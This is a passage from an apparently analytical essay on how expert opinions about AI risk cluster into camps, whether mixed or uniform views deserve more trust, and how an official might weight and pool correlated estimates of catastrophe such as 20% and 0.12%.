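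Two people with the same forecast could still disagree about how to act under uncertainty. For example, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side rejects six of its opponents' claims, including that society can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority, and that it shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

Neither side adopted a mixed view. The table of contents of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists a section on why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. The joint statement doesn't contradict this, since it describes a period in which both worldviews predict much the same events. A person's forecasts for 2028 may therefore reveal little about which worldview they hold.

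### Do mixed views deserve extra weight?

A mixed set of answers is some evidence that a person judged each question separately. Suppose 50 commentators copy their answers to four yes/no questions from one of two opposing camps, and another 50 think for themselves. If the questions are unrelated and opinion on each is evenly divided, about six of the independent thinkers will match a camp by chance and the other 44 will have mixed answers. Everyone with mixed answers is then an independent thinker, compared with about six of the 56 people whose answers match a camp.

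But people who answer carelessly also end up with mixed views. If we add 50 people who guess, only half of those with mixed answers are independent thinkers. If good arguments also connect the questions and lead 30 of the 50 independent thinkers to a camp's full set of answers, independent thinkers make up 31% of the people with mixed answers (20 of 64) and 35% of the people who match a camp (30 of 86). Mixed views are then no longer better evidence of independent thinking. The more strongly good arguments connect the questions, the more likely a mixed view is to come from inconsistency.

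Contrarians are another problem, because someone who always rejects their colleagues' opinion depends on it as much as someone who always accepts it. Unusual opinions also attract attention. A podcast host has more reason to invite an economist who says AGI is already here and will barely change growth than one with conventional views. The people in this section are well known partly because their views are surprising, so we can't judge from them how accurate people with mixed views generally are.

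Mixed views therefore don't deserve extra weight just for being mixed. It is more useful to ask which of the usually paired beliefs a person separates, and why. Whether AI arrives early has little to do with whether alignment is hard, so believing one without the other needs no special explanation. A person who expects a very fast takeoff but almost no risk does need to give a reason, such as confidence that alignment is easy. Byrnes and Cowen both explain in detail why they separate beliefs that usually go together, and readers can check those reasons without deciding whether either man is a good forecaster in general.

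When someone concedes a point to the other camp, it deserves somewhat more attention than a familiar argument from their own. When Alexander says AI will spread slowly through the economy, he is unlikely to be saying it out of loyalty to the *AI 2027* camp, whereas an economist who says the same may be repeating what most economists think. This is a reason to take slow adoption more seriously, but not to trust Alexander more on takeoff or alignment. LEAP could test whether people with mixed views also forecast better by comparing its panelists' scores as questions resolve, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

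## Does neat agreement within a camp count against it?

Uniform views might deserve less trust, even though mixed views earn no extra trust just for being mixed. Someone who thinks that AI will arrive early, improve fast, resist control and overwhelm governments holds four beliefs that all support the same conclusion, which a critic may find too neat. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about effective altruism, made a version of this complaint in 2016 under the name "suspicious convergence". In 2020 the philosopher Joshi made a related argument about political partisans.

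### Why the best option is seldom best twice

Lewis imagines a man called Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. She has reason to suspect that he never looked for the best way to improve welfare and just found a second argument for his favorite cause.

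How surprised she should be depends on how closely the two measures are related. A chart can show this, with each charity as a dot, its value to the arts on one axis and its value to human welfare on the other. If the dots form a shapeless cloud (no convergence), the best charity for the arts could be anywhere on the welfare scale. If they form a rising straight line (strong convergence), the same charity comes first on both. Usually they form a tilted ellipse (weak convergence), so a charity that is excellent for the arts is probably above average for welfare but unlikely to be the best.

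The option that is best on one measure is unlikely to be best on another, for two reasons. The first is that excelling on one measure often means doing worse on the other. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one in ways that make them worse at the other. The second reason is chance. Only one option is best for the arts, but many are nearly as good, and one of those will probably do better on welfare.

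Suppose the two measures follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. With two options, the one that is better on the first measure is also better on the second 67% of the time. With 100 options, the one that is best on the first measure is also best on the second only about 11% of the time. It is therefore less surprising for the same option to be best on both measures when there are few options or when the measures are closely related. It is also less surprising when a few options are far better than all the others, because small differences on the second measure then rarely change the order at the top.

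### Policies that win on every count

Lewis's argument applies directly to AI policies, since people compare them on several measures, such as extinction risk, economic growth, jobs, national security and the concentration of power. If these five measures were unrelated and there were only two policies, the chance that one policy would be best on all five would be 1 in 16. With ten policies, the chance would be 1 in 10,000.

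Debates about whether to speed up or slow down AI offer only two options, so it seems more natural than it should that one of them would be best on every issue. But a slowdown could last six months or thirty years, and it could apply to a few companies or to the whole world. The version that most reduces the risk of extinction is unlikely to also be the best one for workers.

People also have a motive to believe that every consideration supports their position. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, describes a socialist politician who supports trade barriers to protect workers at home. Many economists say these barriers keep people in poorer countries poor, but the politician believes they also help the foreign poor, so he never has to choose between the two groups. The political scientist Robert Jervis called the habit of avoiding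 such trade-offs "belief overkill".

An accelerationist who thinks that faster AI saves lives and that AI cannot end humanity faces no trade-off. Neither does someone who wants a worldwide ban and thinks advanced AI would have brought few benefits anyway. One reader of Lewis's essay suggested another example, the claim that building enormous language models makes AI more capable and is also the best thing for safety.

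Sometimes a single fact explains several advantages. Slower AI development gives safety researchers, regulators and workers more time, so an advocate can reasonably claim that all three would benefit. An advocate who says it would also be good for medical research needs another argument, because extra time doesn't explain that benefit. Modest claims are also easier to believe. Someone who says that a pause would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, help workers a little and delay some new drugs isn't claiming a surprising coincidence.

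### From options to factual beliefs

The argument is about options that compete on several measures, so it needs some changes before it applies to beliefs about AI. If four yes/no questions were unrelated and each answer were equally likely to be true, the most worrying set of answers would have a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely correct, the same as any mixed set. A neat set of answers is therefore not evidence of error by itself.

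To count neat agreement against a camp, a critic also has to argue that the questions are nearly unrelated and that something besides the truth pushes people towards uniform answers. The earlier sections offer some support for both claims. Good arguments barely connect the belief that alignment is hard with the belief that AI will arrive early or that institutions are weak, and people's dispositions, communities and employers can all lead them to hold such beliefs together anyway.

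Lewis also suggests that people can check their own thinking by noticing when they change their mind about one question but not about closely related ones, since those answers should usually change too. Suppose someone opposed AI regulation in 2020 because she thought AGI was fifty years away, and she now expects it within five years but still opposes regulation for a new reason. Or suppose someone feared AI because she thought it would never understand what people want, and her P(doom) stayed exactly the same after language models turned out to understand this fairly well. Either person could be right, but each should check whether she would have found the new reason convincing if she hadn't needed one.

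Keeping one belief after changing another counts against a person only if the two are strongly linked. Someone who comes to expect advanced AI sooner, for example, has little reason to change her view of how hard alignment is.

### Joshi's argument about partisans

Joshi starts from American politics, where opinions on abortion, gun control and the minimum wage go together although they seem to have little to do with each other. His argument has five steps:

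1. The questions that divide the two camps are unrelated, so an answer to one does not commit anyone to an answer to another.
2. A partisan who is justified in taking her side's position every time must think that her side is reliable on these questions.
3. If her side is reliably right wherever the camps disagree, the other side must be reliably wrong there.
4. It is hard to find a believable psychological explanation for a large group being reliably wrong about many unrelated questions.
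5. She should therefore doubt that her side is right about all of them, and moderate her views.

The third step depends on the difference between guessing and being consistently wrong. If physicists and laypeople take a difficult physics test with two choices per question, the physicists' answers will cluster around the truth. The laypeople will mostly guess, so they will get about half the questions right and disagree with one another instead of forming a rival camp. Joshi calls people who guess unreliable and people who consistently pick the wrong answer anti-reliable.

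Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, points out that someone who always wrongly predicts whether a stock will rise is as valuable as someone who always predicts it correctly, because an investor can do the opposite. But he argues that such anti-reliable people are incredibly rare. So neither worried researchers nor accelerationists gain anything by treating the other camp's beliefs about AI risk as evidence for their own.

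Even a well-informed person is unlikely to be right about everything. If she has a 70% chance of being right on each of five independent yes/no questions, her chance of being right on all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

| Correct answers | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 17% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

If one camp is right on all five questions, members of a camp that disagrees on all five must be wrong every time. A person this reliable would get all five wrong only about once in 400 tries, and even someone guessing would do so only once in 32.

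However, the 17% applies equally to a person with mixed views. It rules out strong confidence in the whole set of answers, but it is no reason to doubt any single one, since each is still 70% likely to be right.

### Whether the premises fit the AI debate

The first premise fits AI risk worse than American politics, because several of the questions are linked. Suppose a person has a 70% chance of being right about takeoff speed, and her answers to four other questions depend partly on that one. If she is right about takeoff, she has an 85% chance of being right on each of the others, and if she is wrong, the chance is 35%. Each answer is still 70% likely to be right overall. But her chance of getting all five right is 37%, compared with 17% if the questions were independent, and her chance of getting all five wrong is about 5%, compared with 0.2%. One mistaken belief can therefore make an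 entire camp wrong about most questions, even if its members reason well.

Joshi accepts that the problem shrinks as fewer separate principles explain a camp's positions, and that it disappears as a special problem if a single principle explains them all. He exempts libertarians and Marxists for this reason, although they may be wrong on other grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably be exempted too, because they derive most of their views from the claim that adoption is slow.

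But the usual packages of beliefs in the AI debate probably rest on more than one principle. The pace of progress, the difficulty of alignment and the competence of institutions look like at least three separate starting points. Someone with a 70% chance of being right about each has a 34% chance of being right about all three, so Joshi's problem remains in a milder form.

Hedden identifies a different weakness in the third premise. Opposing camps agree on many questions, but people stop treating a question as political once everyone agrees on it. Suppose two camps consider twenty questions about AI and disagree on five. If the first camp is right about all twenty, the second is still right about fifteen, or 75%, which is an ordinary record. The second camp only looks anti-reliable because people talk about the other five. The AI camps do agree on a lot, as the joint statement from *AI 2027*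 and *AI as Normal Technology* showed.

There are also six main camps rather than two. If one of them is right, the other five are wrong in different ways, which is roughly what one would expect from people who are merely unreliable.

A member of one camp could reply that her side has better judgment. Joshi answers that worse judgment should scatter people's opinions, not gather them into an opposing camp. He thinks a psychological difference is a more promising explanation and considers "negativity bias", a tendency to pay more attention to bad things than good ones. Some research finds more of it among conservatives, but the right amount depends on how dangerous the world is. Likewise, if people worried about AI turned out to be more alert to threats in general, this would count against them only if AI is fairly safe. We would have to settle the dispute about AI before we could say which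 camp has the better disposition.

### Why the truth may attract a cluster too

Hedden argues that belonging to a cluster can make it more likely that a person is right about everything. Suppose 1,000 people judge the five questions separately, each with a 70% chance of being right on each question. About 168 will get all five right, while only about 72 will give any particular set of answers with one mistake. The most common set of answers is therefore the correct one, although most people hold some other set.

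Now suppose many other people form a second cluster by picking a leader and copying all of that leader's answers. Someone who knows only that she is in one of the two clusters has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, up from 17%, but her confidence in each answer that the clusters dispute should fall from 70% to about 50%. Both changes follow because her disputed answers are now likely to be all right or all wrong. Her confidence in the answers that both clusters share should rise to nearly 100%.

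In this model, true and false views can both produce a package, so the existence of a package does not settle whether its members are wrong. The model is harder to use for judging how likely a given AI camp is to be right. It requires many people who make their mistakes independently, but many people in the AI debate have read the same few reports, and one misleading result could lead them all to the same error. When there are more than two clusters, Hedden says a person without other evidence should match her confidence to the share of clusters that agree with her. For AI, this share would depend on whether a commentator counts accelerationists, for example, as one camp or two.

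Hedden acknowledges that people may have evidence about which cluster they are in. They may know the arguments on the question itself, or remember copying their answers. The shape of the clusters could also help. In the example, another 360 people make only one mistake, so the true cluster fades out gradually, while people who copy every answer form a cluster with a sharp edge. But people who copy only most of a leader's answers would also produce a gradual edge, so the shape would be weak evidence even if researchers had the individual answers needed to check it.

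### Biased people can be right

Even if Eleanor is right that Oliver is biased, the opera could still be best for human welfare. Lewis warns against concluding that a claim is false because of how someone came to believe it. But a listener should still consider bias when deciding how much weight to give an argument. Suppose an impartial researcher has an 80% chance of producing a convincing argument that alignment is hard if it is hard, and a 20% chance if it is easy. Hearing the argument should raise a listener's probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%. If a committed advocate's chances are 90% and 60%, the same argument from the advocate should raise it only to 60%. A listener who can check the argument herself has less need to discount it for bias.

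Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, defends one form of bias, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. A person who finds real flaws in a study that contradicts her view has good reason to discount it, so two reasonable people can read the same studies and end up disagreeing more. Westfall argues that even people who notice this happening don't always need to become less confident.

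That seems too generous in simple cases. Suppose a skeptic reads five studies that suggest AI systems deceive their users and five that suggest they don't, and about 40% of such studies are flawed. If she checks only the five that suggest deception, she will discard two of them and conclude that the evidence favors her view by five to three. But she should expect two of the unchecked studies to be flawed too, which would leave three on each side.

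The suspicion of bias applies to every camp. Safety researchers and AI investors both have a stake in the debate over AI risk, and critics of AI's present harms gain attention for their subject if nobody worries about superintelligence. Worsnip gives a subtler example of a religious philosopher whose theory of evidence protects her faith, because it allows people to keep their beliefs when equally capable people disagree. Trusting or distrusting long theoretical arguments could protect someone's view of AI in the same way.

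Lewis gave examples of suspicious convergence from work on global poverty and animal welfare but could not think of good ones from work on the far future, which includes AI risk. He guessed that either he was biased or fewer people with weak reasoning take up such an obscure subject. He also admitted that he had made similar arguments.

### Insider knowledge or insider belief

Members of a camp can reply that they hold its views because they know more. If Oliver has spent his life in the opera, he may have seen benefits that outsiders miss. Lewis suggests three ways to tell this kind of knowledge from bias, but researchers have not systematically applied any of them to AI risk.

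The first is to check whether insiders do better on related questions, for example by predicting where other experts' opinions will move. There is some evidence that they do on the pace of AI. People with short timelines predicted most benchmark scores for 2025 fairly well, and calls in 2026 for a slower pace suggest that opinion inside the industry has moved towards the worried camps. But campaigning can also change opinions, and people who predict benchmarks well may not be good at predicting whether people can control AI. The forecasts from the adversarial collaboration should provide a better test in 2030.

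The second test is which way people's views shift once they know both sides, and whether the better reasoners tend to shift in the same direction. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and points both ways. Steinhardt gained respect for thought experiments, while some concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their risk estimates.

Even if many people moved into the worried camps, the shift would be hard to interpret, because most people hear little about AI risk until fairly late. Lewis makes this point about obscure causes in general. Suppose 10,000 researchers are not worried and 1% of them become worried each year, while 500 are worried and 10% of them stop worrying each year. The worried camp then gains 100 people a year and loses 50, although a worried researcher is ten times as likely to change her mind as an unworried one. To use this test, researchers would have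 to follow people who know both cases well and compare the rates at which they leave each side. Nobody appears to have done this for AI risk.

The third test is whether the order in which people study the arguments affects their conclusions. If people who start with the case for AI risk are more likely to accept it than people who start with the case against it, even after everyone has studied both, then at least one group has given too much weight to what it heard first, though the result wouldn't show which. Nobody seems to have measured this either. Field's experiment gave each respondent one short text, so it could not test order. A university course on AI could do so by randomly assigning students to read the two sides in different orders and asking for their forecasts at the end.

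### How far to move

Joshi suggests that partisans should become less confident, hold less extreme versions of their views and look for the evidence the other side relies on. He rejects simply switching a few beliefs to the other side's, because that would be no better than consulting tea leaves. The adversarial collaboration showed that looking for the other side's evidence may not change much.

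Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, argues that there are neat ways to adjust beliefs in response to disagreement, but no neat way to adjust how people gather evidence when others refuse to do the same. This raises a problem of fairness, because if only one AI camp reads its opponents and softens its views, overall opinion shifts towards the camp that did neither.

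A workable rule starts from Hedden's result that disputed answers should fall to about 50% if nothing else separates the two camps. Someone who has examined the evidence herself does have something else, so she can keep part of her distance from the middle:

new probability = midpoint + s × (old probability − midpoint).

The midpoint is halfway between the two camps' typical answers, and s is the share of her confidence that she could defend with evidence she has checked, without relying on her camp. The table applies the rule to two invented people, a pessimist and a skeptic. Both have studied timelines closely, know some of the arguments about alignment and have mostly borrowed their views on institutions.

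| Belief | s | Pessimist: before → after | Skeptic: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI arrives by 2040 | 0.75 | 80% → 75% | 40% → 45% |
| It is misaligned, if it arrives | 0.5 | 90% → 70% | 10% → 30% |
| Nobody contains it, if it is misaligned | 0.25 | 90% → 60% | 10% → 40% |
| All three | | 65% → 32% | 0.4% → 5% |

Their final estimates differed by a factor of about 160 before the adjustment and by a factor of six afterwards, though neither person changed sides on any question. Each should recalculate P(doom) from the new answers, as the last row does, but not also move it towards the other camp's figure, because that would count the same correction twice.

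A skeptic who thinks the burden of proof lies with people who predict disaster may object to the midpoint. She would say that a far-fetched claim doesn't become half as likely as its supporters think just because they form a camp. That objection is fair, and the fact that beliefs cluster doesn't refute it. Both she and the pessimist would have to defend their starting points with evidence from other cases.

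The value of s is also a guess, and people probably guess too high, because they can easily mistake borrowed opinions for their own. One check is to write down, from memory, the best argument for a belief and the strongest reply to it. Someone who can do neither should use a low value. Yudkowsky, or Narayanan and Kapoor, could reasonably use a value close to 1 for the views they developed themselves, though they may have other reasons to give weight to people who disagree.

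Most members of a camp should therefore change their minds most about beliefs that they borrowed and that their other beliefs don't support. For a worried person, these often include the belief that governments will fail, or that alignment must be hard because AI is coming soon, while for an unworried person they may include the belief that institutions will adapt in time. Someone who has worked through the argument that a fast takeoff leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes has little reason to abandon it just because her friends accept it too. She can also be somewhat more confident in beliefs that the opposing camps share. Both sets of authors, for example, agree that alignment is still unsolved.

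## How to combine opinions that are not independent

An official who belongs to none of the camps may want to combine many experts' estimates into a single probability of an AI catastrophe. Averaging helps because individual mistakes partly cancel, but shared mistakes do not. Before choosing a way to combine the estimates, the official should find out how many independent opinions they represent.

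### The effective number of opinions

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, such as the year when AI will first be able to run a laboratory. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero, have the same variance σ², and correlate at ρ between any two experts. The error of the experts' average then has the variance

σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If m experts made independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions, which is how many independent experts would do as well as the n correlated ones:

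m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/ρ, however many the official consults. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such upper bounds "remarkably low". Survey statisticians use the same calculation for people who live in the same place and tend to answer alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this link to Kish's work in 1965.

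The limit exists because averaging removes only the part of the error unique to each person. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the rest as constant, regardless of the number of experts. If one expert is typically wrong by 10 years and ρ is 0.3, the average of 100 experts is typically wrong by 5.5 years, and adding a million more experts would barely reduce that error.

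A weaker expert who makes different mistakes can be a better addition than a stronger one who makes the same mistakes. Suppose two experts' forecasts each correlate at 0.6 with what happens, and at 0.8 with each other. The average of their forecasts correlates at 0.63 with what happens. Replacing one of them with someone whose forecasts correlate at only 0.5 with what happens, but at 0.2 with the remaining expert's, raises that correlation to 0.71.

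### Correlated errors and correlated answers

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between two people's errors across many questions. It is different from the correlation of −0.25 at the February 2026 summit, which is between the answers to two questions across many people.

Two people who estimate the annual rainfall of 100 cities will mostly agree because both know which cities are in deserts. If the true values have a variance of 9 and each person's errors have a variance of 1, the two sets of answers will correlate at 0.9 even if the errors are unrelated. Someone who put 0.9 into the formula would count 100 such people as 1.1 independent opinions, but they should count as 100 because their errors are unrelated.

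Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and suggests that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. In its main example, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60. But this is a correlation between answers, and part of it presumably came from real differences between good and bad years.

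Experts who agree on a single question can all be wrong in the same direction. Three experts who expect AGI in 2029, 2030 and 2031 seem to know the date precisely, but if it arrives in 2045, they were all 14 to 16 years too early. Experts who disagree more can also share an error, since forecasts of 2030, 2040 and 2050 are all too early if AGI arrives in 2070. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied panels whose forecasts he could check and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites research that found discussion can bring estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

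Nobody can yet measure the errors in people's estimates of P(doom), so any value of ρ for them is a guess. One outcome would hardly show whether 2% or 20% had been the better forecast, and nobody would be left to check after an extinction. Researchers can measure shared errors on shorter-term questions, such as benchmark scores, but to apply the results to P(doom) they would have to assume that people share errors about catastrophe to a similar extent. A ρ of 0.3 doesn't seem too high, given how many people in this debate rely on the same few reports.

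### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

The adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. If the official treats each group as one forecaster, the usual pooling rules give very different answers.

The mean of the probabilities is about 10%. This is the right figure if one of the groups is right and the official has no idea which, because she then sees the risk as equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors this rule for someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) accept averaging as a fair procedure that gives everyone a say, but not as a good way to use the evidence behind people's opinions.

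The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product. The groups' odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. Dietrich and List support geometric pooling when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. Geometric pooling handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles each group's odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double too. Under the mean of probabilities, the pooled figure would rise from 10.1% to 16.8%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

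But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the skeptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, it would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%, while the mean of probabilities would stay at 10%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and several people in the 2022 tournament gave that answer. This sensitivity is a serious weakness if people choose how many zeros to put after the decimal point more or less at random.

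The geometric mean of odds can give too much weight to a very confident opinion. Suppose one guide thinks there is a 50% chance that a mushroom is deadly and another thinks the chance is one in a billion. The geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000, but most people would still not eat the mushroom, because the confident guide may have confused two species.

If members of a camp tend to be right or wrong together, the official's situation is like the mushroom case, and the mean of probabilities is the more natural choice. The weights need not be equal, though. An official who gives the concerned group a 10% chance of being right should arrive at about 2%.

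### Pushing the result away from 50%

Forecasters sometimes "extremize" a pooled probability, which means moving it further from 50%. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after seeing separate, equally strong evidence that an event will happen. Both averaging rules give 70%, but someone who had seen all the evidence would say 84%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that fixed-weight averages of probabilities are underconfident. If both people had instead read the same article, 70% would be right.

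Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives a rule that covers both cases. For equally skilled and well-calibrated forecasters, it can be written as

L = L₀ + m × average of (Lᵢ − L₀),

where Lᵢ is the log odds of each forecaster's answer, L₀ is the log odds from which everyone started, and m is the effective number of opinions. Here ρ measures how far the forecasters' log odds move together among events with the same outcome. If ρ is 1, m is 1 and the rule gives the geometric mean of the odds. If ρ is 0, m equals the number of forecasters, and each person's evidence counts in full. Dietrich and List call a rule of this second kind multiplicative pooling and recommend it when people have private information.

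For example, if two forecasters both start at 50%, then one moves to 70% and the other to 80%, the pooled answer is 76% at a correlation of 0.95 but 90% at a correlation of zero. *Tell Me Why* (2025) derives the same weights for experts who report one after another.

Kahn also tested several rules on ten simulated experts. The rule that assumed independence became much less accurate as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Plain averaging did badly when the correlation was low, but it was about as good as his own rule once the correlation reached 0.5.

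Most experts on AI risk have access to the same published results, so the effective number of independent opinions is probably small and there is little reason to extremize. There would be more reason to extremize if the official consulted people with separate evidence, such as employees of different companies who had each tested an unreleased model.

P(doom) poses another problem, because nobody agrees on the starting point. The next table applies multiplicative pooling to the two groups' figures.

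| Shared starting probability | Pooled P(doom) |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.12% | 20% |

If the starting probability is 0.12%, the skeptics have learned nothing and the concerned group has found strong evidence of danger, so the pooled answer is 20%. If it is 20%, the concerned group has learned nothing and the skeptics have found strong evidence of safety, so the pooled answer is 0.12%. The groups' dispute over the burden of proof was largely about which starting probability to use, so the official cannot extremize without taking sides in it. Pushing the pooled estimate away from 50% by default favors the skeptics, because both groups' estimates are below 50%.

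### One voice per camp

A survey rarely reaches equal numbers from each camp. Suppose 90 respondents from one camp say 20% and 10 from the other say 0.12%. The mean is 18% if each respondent gets equal weight, but 10% if each camp does.

*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* supports something close to the second approach. If experts form clusters whose errors are independent of one another, the best estimate is a weighted average of the clusters' averages. If errors within each camp correlate at 0.5, the 90 people count as 2.0 independent opinions and the 10 count as 1.8, so the camps should get almost equal weight. If the correlation is only 0.05, they count as 16.5 and 6.9, and the larger camp should get about 70% of the weight.

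The result then depends on how the official defines the camps. For example, she might count the normal-technology camp and the skeptics of current methods separately, which would give low estimates two votes out of three. The table shows how much such choices change the result.

| How the official counts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By heads, 90 concerned and 10 skeptics | 18% | 13% |
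| By heads, 10 concerned and 90 skeptics | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| One voice for each of the two camps | 10% | 1.7% |
| Concerned group split into two camps | 13% | 4.0% |
| Skeptics split into two camps | 6.7% | 0.7% |

Splitting a camp into two opinions is reasonable only if the two halves make different errors. MIRI and *AI 2027* disagree about policy, but if both are wrong about how AI systems acquire goals, both will be wrong about P(doom) for the same reason. We can't use existing labels to decide whether to split a camp, because commentators created them for other purposes. The errors of opposing camps aren't fully independent either, because both sides can underestimate the same trend.

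### Weighting by record

The official could avoid counting camps by giving more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate. This works well in some fields. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) analyzed 49 expert panels whose answers researchers could check against known values. Compared with a simple average of the experts' medians, weighting experts by performance and combining their full probability distributions reduced the prediction error by 58%. Combining the distributions with equal weights reduced the error by 29%, so about half of the improvement came from using the experts' stated uncertainty rather than from giving more weight to better experts.

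Cooke and colleagues also shuffled the experts' assessments at random and found that luck could not explain such large differences in performance. But the method needs checkable questions that draw on the same knowledge as the question of interest, and nobody knows which questions those are for AI catastrophe.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the first results from the 2022 tournament, covering the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

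Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
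| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. So the superforecasters did worse where technology advanced quickly and better where it advanced slowly, which is what we would expect if they trusted base rates more. Which group has the better record therefore depends partly on which technologies the organizers asked about.

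The participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. But it didn't clearly beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends, which suggests that pooling left a good deal of shared error.

The institute also compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With at most 169 people, the 95% interval around each would be at least ±0.15, so a weak relationship could exist. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. The result still gives the official no reason to weight people's P(doom) estimates by their general forecasting accuracy.

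The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, in which people underestimated AI companies' revenue, is a narrower test. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These were their median forecasts for the end of the year:

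| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

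The respondents also forecast changes in OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and a 30% chance that the rating for biological and similar weapons would rise to high. All three happened.

Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher forecasts on benchmarks than those who expected it later. The two groups were similarly accurate, and the later group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. Few skeptics took part, so the survey doesn't show that worried people forecast better than skeptics.

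LEAP could eventually provide a broader test. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model had already reached that score by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts. The institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

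### From accuracy about progress to catastrophe

The tournament results are some evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. On the four AI outcomes, the experts gave probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65, so an official who began with equal trust in the two groups would end up 98% in favor of the experts.

That calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, but improvements in the same models produced all of them. The effective number of questions can therefore be smaller than the actual number, as it can with people. If the four outcomes together carry only as much information as one typical outcome, the ratio is about 2.8, and the official's trust in the experts rises from 50% to 74%.

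This trust also applies only to the experts' view of *progress*. LEAP's conditional forecasts suggest that even complete agreement about pace would leave most of the gap between 0.12% and 20%. The rest of the disagreement is about whether people can control very capable AI and limit the damage if they fail. A good record on mathematics benchmarks shows little about that. OpenAI's danger ratings are more relevant, but they measure what a model could do in the wrong hands or without supervision, not how likely anyone is to lose control of it.

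### Reporting and pooling the cruxes

The official should report each camp's figure before giving any average. If she reports only the average of 10%, readers won't learn that one group says 20% and the other says 0.12%, or that almost nobody in either group believes 10%. If she also needs a single figure, perhaps to compare AI with other dangers, she should state the weight she gave each camp and show the result under at least two pooling rules.

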